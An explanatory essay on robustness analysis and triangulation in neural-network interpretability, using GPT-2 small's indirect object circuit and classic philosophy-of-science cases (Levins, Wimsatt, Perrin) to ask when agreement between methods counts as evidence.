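# Robustness analysis and triangulation in interpretability: testing whether a finding survives a change of method

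## Interpretability findings and the choices behind them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Training produces a network with millions or billions of numerical weights but no explanation of what they do, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. They report, for instance, that a network contains a detector for some concept, or that a few of its parts carry out some task. Each finding is a claim about what one trained network represents or computes, and where. It depends on choices in the analysis that another competent analyst could have made differently.

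Robustness analysis means repeating the work with different choices of method to see whether the finding stays the same. Triangulation means testing one claim with methods that rest on different assumptions and are prone to different errors. Both ideas go back to Richard Levins and William Wimsatt, who asked why agreement between different methods should count as evidence.

### The parts of a transformer

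A language model reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Most language models are transformers, in which each position has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream. The stream starts as a code for the token and its place in the text, and a series of layers then updates it. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Every head and block reads the stream and adds its output back in. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits.

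A model's weights stay the same after training. Its activations, the numbers passing through its parts, differ with every input, and most interpretability methods record or overwrite them.

Much of the work on robustness uses GPT-2 small, an old and very small OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each and a residual stream of 768 numbers at each position. All the model's parts add their output to this stream, so a head can read the output of any part in an earlier layer. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, with an edge from each part to every later part that can read its output. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and 32,491 edges, treating the three inputs of each head (query, key and value) as separate.

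### Features, circuits and attribution maps

Describing a network neuron by neuron or head by head works badly because single neurons and heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have multiple unrelated roles.

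A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies different units. It is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An activation vector $x$ becomes

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

where the $d_i$ are the directions, $f_i(x) \geq 0$ is the strength of direction $i$ on this input, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the sum misses. Training pushes the error down while keeping most of the $f_i$ at zero. In the SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small's attention layers, often fewer than 20 entries were active at once. One dictionary entry is a latent. An analyst reads the texts on which a latent is most active, works out what they have in common, and reports the latent as a feature of the network.

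A circuit is a subgraph of the network's parts and connections that is said to produce a given behaviour. Researchers find circuits by ablation, which means overwriting an internal activation with zero, an average, or its value on some other input, and measuring how much the output changes. They discard the parts that make little difference, and the rest is the circuit. Ablation with a value from another input is usually called activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The first run stores the activations on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The second uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt with one part's activation restored from the first run. If the answer "Paris" comes back, that part matters for producing it.

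An attribution map divides the responsibility for an output among the words of the input or the parts of the network. The rules for doing this often use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one number changed slightly. Integrated gradients, a common rule, takes the gradient at several steps between a reference input and the real one, averages the results, and multiplies by the difference between the two inputs. Sharkey and colleagues trace such methods to the question of why a model made one particular decision, whereas researchers who study circuits want to know how a model handles a whole class of problems.

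### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, and GPT-2 small usually gives it a higher probability than "John". The corrupted version changes only the names: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The next word should still be a name, but no name occurs twice, so nothing singles one out as the answer. Both sentences come from *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), which describes the circuit for this task as the most studied in any language model.

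Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) published that circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

They then worked backwards from the output. For each head, they swapped in its activation from the matching three-name sentence, but only along the direct route from that head to the output, and recorded the change in the logit difference. Swapping any of three heads near the end of the network caused a large drop. These "name mover" heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. Applying the same procedure to the name movers' inputs revealed four heads that make the name movers attend less to "John".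 A further step back led to heads that detect that "John" has occurred before. The full circuit has 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes. Together, these heads find the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that remains.

To check the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with an average over three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit alone kept 87% of it. This kind of score is called a circuit's faithfulness.

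Another of their experiments shows that the list of 26 heads depends on which tests they ran. When they ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Without this experiment, they would have had good reason to publish a circuit of 18 heads.

### Seven choices in one analysis

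*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate. For each pair of clean and corrupted sentences, the analyst patches each edge and scores it by the change in the output measure. The analyst then averages each edge's scores over a sample of pairs and applies a selection rule to the averages to decide which edges form the circuit. The circuit therefore depends on the procedure as well as on the network. Someone trying to find the indirect object circuit again would have to make at least seven decisions.

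1. Which prompts to use. Pooling all the templates suits a claim about the task in general. Analysing each template separately is just as reasonable, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) takes that course on the ground that different templates activate distinct circuits.

2. What to put in place of an ablated activation. Wang and colleagues used an average. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer the value from a single corrupted sentence, and cite the argument that averages can push a network into states it would never reach on real text.

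3. Whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes what every later part reads. Ablating an edge changes what one later part reads, which is more precise and usually costs more computation. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes, and when Miller and colleagues retested it by edges the faithfulness score came out substantially higher.

4. How to measure the output. The two obvious candidates are the logit difference and the plain probability of "Mary". Probability is easier to interpret, but Zhang and Nanda found that it can miss heads that work against the right answer. With one kind of corrupted prompt, probability picked out one of the two such heads in the published circuit and the logit difference picked out both.

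5. Where to set the threshold. Effects come in all sizes, while a head is either in the circuit or out of it. A strict cut-off gives a short list that may leave out real contributors, and a loose one lets in passengers. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) mentions an earlier search that could recover two known types of head only with a threshold so low that many extraneous heads came in too.

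6. Which random seed to use. The seed determines which names, places and objects fill the templates. Seed 0 and seed 42 are equally defensible, since nobody has a reason to prefer either. (Training an SAE involves a seed of its own, and that one matters as well.)

7. Which search method to use. Measuring every edge exactly takes two runs of the network per edge per sentence, or about 32 million runs for GPT-2 small and 500 sentences. The alternative is edge attribution patching, which estimates each edge's effect by multiplying a gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. It is far cheaper, and it is an approximation.

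The seed is worth varying, even though it seems the least likely of the seven choices to matter. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 sentences of this type and looked for the latent most strongly associated with wrong answers among the 24,576 in a published SAE. They found one labelled as relating to cryptographic keys, which was active almost only when the object changing hands was "the keys". When they repeated the analysis with five prompt seeds, the behavioural finding held every time, with the model failing on between 75.0% and 93.3% of the sentences about keys. The finding about the network's internals did not hold, as the latent ranked first in only one of the five runs.

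Two options at each of seven points make $2^7 = 128$ different analyses. Three options make 2,187. A complete set of choices is a specification, and Mahale counted the specifications for this very task and model using only options found in published code. There were seven search objectives, seven ways to ablate, four kinds of corrupted sentence, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five seeds. Two of the seven ways to ablate make no use of corrupted sentences, which leaves $5 \times 4 + 2 = 22$ combinations of ablation and corruption, and the total is

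$$7 \times 22 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 18{,}480.$$

A typical publication reports only one or a few of these, and the field has not settled on a standard one. Miller and colleagues compared the ablation procedures of seven well-known studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one respect.

Many of the 18,480 specifications could lead to the same conclusion, so their number alone does not show that the findings are unreliable. The only way to find out is to run them. Some options change the question as well as the method. Miller and colleagues point out that with zero ablation, the circuit has to include the components that determine that a name should come next. Replacing activations with their average over three-name sentences leaves those components working, so the circuit covers only the choice between names. Two analysts who choose different ablations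 can get different circuits and both be right, provided each states which question they are answering.

### Three meanings of "robust"

In most of machine learning, "robust" describes a network whose outputs hold up when someone disturbs its inputs. GPT-2 small is not very robust in this sense. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, so that both names now occurred twice, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, against 0.7% on ordinary sentences. This is a defect in the network and, if anything, a point in favour of the finding. They had designed the sentences from the circuit, reasoning that a network which relies on spotting the repeated name should falter when both names repeat. (They concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without the circuit.)

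A finding can also be called robust when the same mechanism appears in other trained networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found consistent circuits for indirect object identification across different sizes of the Pythia family of language models. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, and again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, though not all of them attended to the two names. This kind of robustness concerns networks in general. The description of the circuit in GPT-2 small could be accurate even if no other model had that circuit.

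Robustness analysis in interpretability addresses a third question, whether a finding about one fixed network survives a change in the analysis. Méloux and colleagues use "variance" for what happens when the analyst draws a new sample of sentences and "robustness" for what happens when the analyst changes the method or its settings. This distinction helps find the cause of a disagreement, because a larger sample can reduce variance but won't improve robustness. A finding counts as robust here only if it survives both kinds of change, since another sample would have been as defensible as another metric.

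## Why agreement between methods counts as evidence: Levins, Wimsatt and their critics

A finding can survive every change of method and still be false, so we need an argument that surviving such changes is evidence. Richard Levins, a population biologist, gave one for mathematical models in the 1960s. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of science, extended it to observation and measurement. Critics have disputed the argument since 1993, mostly as it applies to models.

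### Levins on models with false assumptions

Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a complete model of an ecosystem would need perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured quantities, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Nobody could solve the equations, and the solution would mean nothing to a human reader anyway. Biologists therefore simplify, and every simplification is false in some respect. A simplified model's result may come from what the model gets right or from one of the simplifications.

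His remedy was to treat the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to similar results, the result probably doesn't come from any one simplification, because models without that simplification also produce it. Levins summed up the idea in a phrase philosophers still quote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and called a result reached this way a robust theorem.

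One of his robust theorems is that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they come to tolerate a wide range of conditions. His first model allows only two environments. It gives every type of individual a fitness curve of the same shape, centred on different conditions. The second model allows a continuous range of environments and a curve of any shape, but fixes the area $A$ under the curve, so that doing better in one environment means doing worse in another. Let $P(s)$ be how often environment $s$ occurs and $W(s)$ the population's fitness there. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the best curve is the one with the highest average of $\log W(s)$, and that is

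$$W(s) = A\,P(s).$$

Fitness is distributed across environments in proportion to how common each one is, and a more variable environment produces a broader niche. Levins noticed that both models describe the best possible population and leave out genetics. He therefore added a third model, in which one gene has two variants and the rules of inheritance limit which populations can exist, and found that the theorem still held.

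He also gave an example of a theorem that fails. In the standard equation for population growth,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r x (K - x)}{K},$$

$x$ is the size of the population, $r$ its intrinsic growth rate and $K$ the number that the environment can support. A high $r$ leads to a smaller population on average, because it speeds up the crash whenever $x$ is above $K$. Another biologist, Leigh, had derived the same result from equations for many predators and prey with no $K$ in them, so two rather different models agreed. But Levins traced both results to the same feature, the faster crash, which real populations may not have. He also pointed out that adding a predation term $-px$ to the right-hand side can reverse the result. The population then settles at $x = K(1 - p/r)$, which rises with $r$. Levins concluded that nobody could assert the theorem as a biological fact.

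### Wimsatt on detection and measurement

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) found the same reasoning far outside mathematical modelling. People believe a table is there because they see and feel its edges in the same place, and few illusions fool both senses in the same way. Wimsatt's robustness analysis has four steps. The investigator examines several independent ways of deriving, detecting or measuring something, and looks for what stays the same across them. Besides counting the methods that agree, the investigator then works out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on, and explains any cases where it breaks down.

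Wimsatt used reliability theory to explain why extra routes to a conclusion help. Suppose that each step in an argument has a probability $q$ of being wrong. A chain of $m$ steps holds only if every step does, which has probability $(1-q)^m$. If $m$ independent arguments support the same conclusion, and each has probability $q$ of being wrong, they all fail with probability $q^m$. With $q = 0.1$, a ten-step chain holds about 35% of the time, while three independent arguments all fail 0.1% of the time. The second figure is correct only if the arguments are independent. If there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes every method fail, the chance that they all fail is at least 5%, however many methods the investigator adds.

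Wimsatt treats robustness as a sign that something is real and not an artefact of the method used to find it. He presents this as a fallible rule of thumb, and one of his examples shows that a real thing can fail the test. To sharpen satellite pictures of Mars, scientists combined many images, so that random noise averaged out and the planet's fixed features stood out. The moon Deimos was in a different place each time, so the procedure removed it along with the noise. The scientists knew that Deimos was there, so they adjusted the program until it reappeared. An analyst who keeps only what every method finds in a network could lose real features in the same way, without knowing that anything was missing.

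### Perrin and Avogadro's number

Philosophers' standard example of robustness comes from physics. In the early twentieth century, some scientists still regarded atoms and molecules as a convenient fiction. The French physicist Jean Perrin argued that they were real by showing that very different experiments gave about the same value for Avogadro's number $N$. This is the number of molecules in one mole of a substance (about 2 grams of hydrogen gas, for example).

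In one experiment, Perrin suspended tiny grains of resin in water. Gravity pulls the grains down while collisions with water molecules scatter them upwards, so they thin out with height $h$ according to

$$n(h) = n(0)\, e^{-N m g h / RT},$$

where $m$ is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $R$ is the gas constant and $T$ is the temperature. Perrin counted grains at different heights under a microscope and solved for $N$. The result was $6.83 \times 10^{23}$.

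In another, he followed single grains as they wandered about. The variance of a grain's displacement along one direction after time $t$ is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{R T\, t}{3 \pi \eta a N},$$

where $\eta$ is the viscosity of the water and $a$ the radius of the grain, 0.212 micrometres in one set of measurements. This gave $6.88 \times 10^{23}$.

A third method uses radium, with no grains or water. Radium emits alpha particles, which become helium atoms. Physicists counted the particles and measured how much helium collected. Dividing the count by the amount of helium gave $6.4 \times 10^{23}$ atoms in a mole.

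Perrin had thirteen such determinations by 1913. The modern value is $6.022 \times 10^{23}$, so these three were 13%, 14% and 6% too high. That is still very close agreement, because if molecules did not exist, there would have been no reason to expect the experiments to yield numbers of even roughly the same size.

### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning behind all these cases has three premises:

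1. Several methods gave the same result.
2. The methods rest on different assumptions, so they would go wrong for different reasons.
3. Methods that go wrong for different reasons would be unlikely to agree on an artefact.

It follows that the result is probably not an artefact. In terms of probability, the agreement multiplies the odds that the result is real by

$$\frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{artefact})},$$

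and it is strong evidence when the bottom of this fraction is much smaller than the top.

Perrin could easily tell whether his methods agreed, since every experiment produced a value for the same number. Agreement is harder to judge in interpretability, where one method may produce a list of attention heads and another a direction in an SAE's dictionary. Researchers have to decide what counts as a match, and under a loose enough standard almost any two results will match. Selective reporting can also make agreement seem like much stronger evidence than it is, as when an analyst tries ten methods and publishes only the three that agreed.

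Differences between methods can be superficial. Two of Perrin's experiments used the radius of the grains, and an underestimate of the radius would have raised both values of $N$. The helium measurement did not use the radius, so it adds more evidence than a third experiment with grains would have.

Wimsatt's main example of false robustness, the mathematical models of group selection, is much worse. Group selection is the idea that evolution can favour a trait because it helps whole groups to survive or multiply. By 1978 biologists had published a dozen models of it, and almost all of them implied that it matters only in rare circumstances. The biologist Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles in the laboratory and found that selection between groups could overwhelm opposing selection between individuals. When he went back to the models, he found five recurring assumptions, all of them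 unrealistic, and each made group selection look less effective. One, for example, in effect let groups differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they reproduced. Every model made at least three of the assumptions, and five models made all five, so although different people had built the models, their agreement was closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so prejudice does not explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames a shared habit of treating a group as just a collection of individuals.

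Agreement between methods supports a precise claim much more than a vague one, because chance agreement is less likely when there are more possible wrong answers. If three methods each picked one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random as the most important, all three would pick the same head once in $144^2 = 20{,}736$ attempts. If they instead tossed coins to decide whether one particular head matters, all three would agree a quarter of the time.

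Methods can also agree because they are insensitive. Two instruments that always give the same reading, whatever they are pointed at, will agree perfectly. To guard against this, Wimsatt cites a requirement that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske called discriminant validity. The methods should agree when applied to the same thing, but their results should change when they are applied to something different.

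### Orzack and Sober's objection, and the replies

In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober published a critique of Levins's essay. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, quotes their judgement that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition". Their main objection is logical, and Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, restates it as three cases. If one of a set of models is known to be true, and every model in the set implies a result $R$, then $R$ is true. If all the models are known to be false, their agreement on $R$ does not make $R$ true. If nobody knows whether any of them is true, $R$ is also unproven. Levins had described his models as lies, which puts them in the second case. Orzack and Sober also worried that the method seemed to offer a way to reach the truth without observation.

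Levins answered that a useful model is neither simply true nor simply false. It has a core $C$, which the modeller believes or wants to test, and a variable part $V_i$, which is there for convenience. Suppose that $C$ with $V_1$ implies $R$, that $C$ with $V_2$ implies $R$, and so on. Then

$$C \text{ and } (V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or } V_3 \ldots) \Rightarrow R.$$

If the $V_i$ cover every admissible alternative, one of them must hold, so $C$ alone implies $R$. In practice they never cover everything, but the wider their range, the more confident the modeller can be that $R$ depends on the core. Levins replied that observation plays a role both when the modeller chooses the core and when someone tests the predictions.

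This reply meets the logical objection, but the models then jointly support only the conditional claim that if $C$ holds, so does $R$. Asserting $R$ itself requires separate evidence for $C$, which more models with the same core can't provide.

Michael Weisberg's 2006 reconstruction makes this explicit. As Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, summarise it, the procedure has four steps:

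1. Collect a sufficiently diverse group of models that all predict the same result.
2. Look for a structure that the models have in common.
3. Interpret that structure as a claim about causes in the world.
4. State a robust theorem, which has the form "other things being equal, if the common structure is present, the result will occur".

A well-known example is the Volterra principle, which Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, uses to illustrate the current debate. Vito Volterra wanted to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had become more common during the First World War, when there was less fishing. With $x$ for prey and $y$ for predators, the equations are

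$$\dot{x} = \alpha x - \beta x y, \qquad \dot{y} = -\gamma y + \delta x y,$$

and the average populations over time are $\gamma/\delta$ for prey and $\alpha/\beta$ for predators. Fishing that kills both at a rate $\varepsilon$ changes $\alpha$ to $\alpha - \varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ to $\gamma + \varepsilon$. The average number of prey goes up and the average number of predators goes down, so less fishing favours predators. The original model includes the false assumption that prey cannot hide. Later modellers let the prey take cover and derived the same result. The common structure is that predators benefit from more prey while prey suffer from more predators, and the robust theorem ties the result to that structure.

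In 2025 McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued that a derivation like Volterra's is a truth of logic. Standard probability theory assigns such truths a probability of 1 from the outset, so discovering one cannot make anything else more probable. Lehtinen replies that real modellers don't know in advance everything their assumptions imply. When they learn that the result survives without the assumption about hiding, they can reasonably become more confident that it depends on the common structure. But Lehtinen agrees with Orzack and Sober that this is not yet empirical support. The models become evidence about the world only through observations that bear on their shared assumptions.

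Lehtinen also points out that experiments differ from derivations. A derived result follows from assumptions, whereas an experimental result is an observation, so agreement between experiments adds empirical support directly. Most of Orzack and Sober's criticism therefore applies to the niche theorem but not to Perrin's case for molecules.

### Woodward's four kinds of robustness

What the analyst changes determines which side of this line interpretability falls on. Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, distinguishes four kinds of robustness and warns against assuming that the reasons supporting one kind also support another. Each kind has a counterpart in the analysis of a network.

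| Kind | What changes | Example in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential | The assumptions used to draw a conclusion from the same data | A different threshold or output metric, applied to the same stored runs |
| Measurement | The procedure for measuring the same thing | Activation patching and an SAE, both used to test one claim |
| Derivational | The assumptions of a model from which the result follows | A different simplified stand-in for the network |
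| Causal | The background conditions in which a cause operates | New sentence templates, or ablating other heads at the same time |

Most changes of method in interpretability are changes in how the network is measured. The analyst runs the actual network, intervenes on it and records what happens, so the relevant precedent is Perrin's experiments rather than Levins's models. Orzack and Sober's objection is therefore much weaker here, and the case for treating agreement as evidence depends mainly on whether the methods err for different reasons.

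Derivational robustness applies when a simplified model replaces the network. Edge attribution patching, for example, treats the network as if its output changed linearly with each activation. If two such approximations agree, the reason may be a simplification they share. Interpretability researchers can check for this in a way Levins could not, by patching a sample of the edges exactly and comparing the results.

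Testing inferential robustness takes little compute because it needs no new runs. For the same reason, it can't reveal a fault in the existing runs. If the corrupted sentences were badly chosen, the problem affects the results whichever threshold or metric is used.

A failure of causal robustness may reflect how the network works. For example, the effect of a backup head in GPT-2 small depends on whether the name movers are working. An analyst who finds a large effect in one condition and a small one in the other has made no mistake and should report both. A change in the type of ablation is hard to place in the table, because zero ablation and mean ablation can test different things about the network.

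### Two applications to machine learning

Freiesleben and Grote give three reasons why the classical account does not transfer unchanged to machine learning. First, Levins and Weisberg wanted models that capture how the world works, whereas machine learning researchers put predictive performance first. Second, the classical method requires finding the structure that several models share, which is hard with trained networks because they are opaque. Third, machine learning researchers usually test one model on many kinds of data. When they have several different models, they tend to combine them for better predictions and seldom study what the models have in common.

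These reasons apply to networks as predictors and have less force for analyses of a network. An interpretability researcher does want an accurate account of how the network works, and can compare several analyses of it much as Perrin compared several measurements of one number. The network's opacity is the reason for doing the analysis. The researcher still has to know what the methods have in common, but can inspect their assumptions in a way that isn't possible with a network's weights.

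Freiesleben and Grote also offer a definition of robustness that suits interpretability. A target is robust to a modifier if it stays stable, within a certain tolerance, when the modifier changes over a certain range. In interpretability, the target is the finding and the modifier is the analysis. The range is the set of choices that a competent analyst could defend, and the tolerance is how far the finding may shift before it counts as a different one. Nobody can check a claim that a circuit is "robust" unless it specifies the range and the tolerance.

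Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply the idea directly to explanations of neural networks, and separate two properties. Explanatory robustness is agreement across methods. Let $X(z)$ and $\hat{X}(z)$ be the explanations that two methods give for the same input and output $z$. The methods agree if

$$d\big(X(z),\, \phi(\hat{X}(z))\big) < \varepsilon,$$

where $\phi$ translates the second explanation into the form of the first, $d$ measures the distance between them, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. There is a second condition, which corresponds to discriminant validity. Clearly different cases should, at least as a rule, receive different explanations. The two methods must also be trying to explain the same thing, so it makes no sense to compare an explanation of a single prediction with one of the network's overall behaviour.

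Explanation method robustness means that a single method explains similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Schuster and Boge argue that researchers should establish this property before comparing methods. If a method's output changes a lot when the input barely changes, its agreement with another method on any particular input may be a coincidence. This consistency is not sufficient, though, because two methods can each be perfectly consistent and still contradict each other.

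Popular methods have failed on both counts. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which SHAP and LIME, two widely used attribution methods, rarely agreed. They also cite an image classifier whose saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered, looked almost the same for two very different predictions. In another study, adding a constant to the input data changed the maps even though the network's prediction stayed the same.

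The user has to choose the translation, the distance and the tolerances, so two analysts could apply the criteria to the same explanations and reach opposite verdicts. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that the studies they cite show only that failing the criteria is a bad sign. To find out how much passing them raises the chance that an explanation is correct, researchers would need test cases in which the correct explanation is already known.

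## Choosing methods that do not share their errors

Adding methods helps much less when one flaw could mislead them all, and a small calculation shows how much less.

### Three positive results, with and without a shared artefact

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a certain attention head belongs to the mechanism behind some behaviour. Before any test, the probability is 0.2. Each method detects a head that belongs with probability 0.8, and gives a false positive for a head that doesn't with probability 0.3. After one positive result, Bayes' theorem gives

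$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.16}{0.40} = 0.40.$$

If three methods err independently and all give a positive result, the probability is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8^3}{0.2 \times 0.8^3 + 0.8 \times 0.3^3} = \frac{0.1024}{0.1240} \approx 0.83.$$

Now suppose that half of each method's false-positive rate, 0.15, comes from a single artefact common to all three, such as a badly chosen set of corrupted sentences. Whenever the artefact is present, all three methods give a false positive together. In the other 85% of cases each errs on its own with probability $0.15/0.85 \approx 0.176$, which keeps its overall rate at 0.3. The chance of three false positives at once is then

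$$0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.176^3 \approx 0.155,$$

almost six times the 0.027 for independent methods, and the probability that the head belongs is only

$$\frac{0.1024}{0.1024 + 0.8 \times 0.155} \approx 0.45.$$

The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

| Positive results from | Probability that the head belongs |
|---|---|
| One method | 0.40 |
| Two methods that share the artefact | 0.48 |
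| Three methods that share the artefact | 0.45 |
| Two independent methods | 0.64 |
| Two methods that share the artefact and one that cannot produce it | 0.71 |
| Three independent methods | 0.83 |

Adding a third method that shares the artefact slightly lowers the probability that the head is real. Each method misses a real head one time in five, but the artefact produces a positive result every time, so a longer run of positives is more likely to come from the artefact. Even if the methods always detected the same real heads, the probability could not exceed $0.16/(0.16 + 0.12) \approx 0.57$ however many were used, which is lower than two independent methods achieve.

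The three positive results look the same in every case. To know which row applies, the analyst has to know how the methods work and what could make them fail.

### What independence has to mean

The simplest definition would be that one method's result doesn't change the probability of another's. That can't be right, because two good methods ought to agree. With the numbers above, the chance of a positive result from the second method rises from 0.40 to 0.50 once the first has given one, simply because both respond to the same head. The calculation assumed something weaker, conditional independence. Once it is settled whether the head belongs ($H$) or not, neither result says anything further about the other:

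$$P(R_1, R_2 \mid H) = P(R_1 \mid H)\,P(R_2 \mid H),$$

and likewise if $H$ is false.

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that good science often fails even this test. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water and suspected that the cause was peculiar to that plant. He tried pollen from other plants and then powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they all moved. Perrin later used such experiments to argue that the motion comes from the liquid. The experiments were far from independent, because the particles sat in the same liquid under much the same conditions, and a fault in how Brown suspended them could have spoiled every experiment. But each one ruled out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not. The Sphinx fragment, for example, ruled out a vital force in living matter.

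On Schupbach's account, this is what makes a new method worth adding. Let $E$ be the results so far, $H$ the hypothesis, and $H'$ a rival that would also explain $E$. The new method should be very likely to give the result $R_n$ if $H$ is true and very unlikely to give it if $H'$ is true:

$$P(R_n \mid H, E) \approx 1, \qquad P(R_n \mid H', E) \approx 0.$$

If the result does appear, $H'$ is ruled out and $H$ becomes more probable. The gain is larger if $H'$ was already plausible and fitted the earlier results well. In the attention head example, after two positives from methods that share the artefact, the probability is about 0.48 that the head belongs, 0.45 that the artefact is to blame, and 0.08 that the two methods made separate mistakes. The artefact is therefore the rival to test, and a positive from a third method that cannot produce it raises the probability that the head belongs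 to 0.71.

That third method still misses one real head in five, so it falls short of Schupbach's first condition. Lehtinen objects to the condition because a new result is almost certain in advance only if the change of method was already expected to make no difference. For choosing methods, the result only has to be much more likely under $H$ than under the rival, even if it is not almost certain.

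Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, defend conditional independence, but apply it to the physical processes that produce the data. They treat triangulation as a check on whether a result is an artefact of one method. Two methods are independent if they work through different kinds of causal process, so that a bias in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Complete independence is an ideal, but partial independence still adds some support. They agree that changing the pollen is a legitimate robustness test, but do not count it as triangulation because it controls only for errors involving the particle. Triangulation changes as much as possible at once, which gives some protection against errors that nobody has thought of. Changing one thing at a time helps identify the cause when a result disappears. Thompson (2020),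 in *Robustness in the Life Sciences*, also separates the two strategies, and describes triangulation as an inference to a common cause.

Whether two methods are independent depends partly on the claim they are used to test. Kuorikoski and Marchionni give the example of functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, and magnetoencephalography, which tracks electric currents in the brain. The two are fairly independent as evidence that a brain area is active, but not as evidence that it performs a particular cognitive function, because both then rely on the same hypotheses about which functions are located where. Similarly, two methods may be independent as evidence that a network's layer affects the choice between "he" and "she". But if the female nouns in the test sentences are also rarer words, both methods could lead researchers to mistake a representation of word frequency for one of gender.

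They consider the objection that nobody has a general test for which assumptions are shared. They answer that researchers find out case by case, often by experiment. Neuroscientists came to trust functional MRI when someone stimulated a macaque's brain directly and the images matched, although the physics behind the signal was still poorly understood. They also consider the objection that if only independence matters, repeating one method should be enough. They accept this for a method with no systematic bias. Repeating a biased method only reproduces the bias, so rerunning activation patching with five more prompt seeds does not correct a fault in the way the analyst corrupts the sentences.

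### Where eliminating rivals breaks down

In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) accepts that Schupbach's account fits Brown's experiments but denies that it works for most groups of models. Molecular motion can explain why minerals jiggle, but the fact that a drug will stop an epidemic cannot by itself explain why a computer model predicts that it will. The explanation must also include the claim that the models are adequate, and not by luck.

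Schupbach's account has a problem when the models make incompatible assumptions. If the assumptions matter to the result, at most one model can be adequate, and the hypothesis that both are right has probability zero. If they don't matter, both models were bound to give the same answer, and no rival hypothesis predicts a different one. Harris compares the two cases to a detective questioning people in two rooms. In Room A, only one person saw the murder. In Room B, everyone has agreed beforehand to say the same thing, so further questions are useless. Agreement in Room A still helps if the detective knows that somebody there is a witness and has no reason to suspect collusion, because the more people name the same suspect, the more likely it is that the witness is among them. Schupbach's account leaves out this kind of support.

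Harris's criticism, like Orzack and Sober's, matters in interpretability mainly when an analyst replaces the network with a simplified stand-in. Suppose two SAEs divide the same activations into incompatible sets of features, and an analyst takes each set to be the network's own. At most one set can be right, so their agreement about some further result is like the agreement in Room A, except that there may be no witness in the room. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly separates the question of whether SAEs, probes and other methods converge from the question of whether any of them recovers the true factors. Two attribution scores calculated from the same gradient are closer to Room B.

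Schupbach's account is more useful for choosing a method when the analyst suspects a specific artefact. Otherwise, Kuorikoski and Marchionni's advice to change the whole process is better. In both cases, the analyst needs to know the assumptions behind each method.

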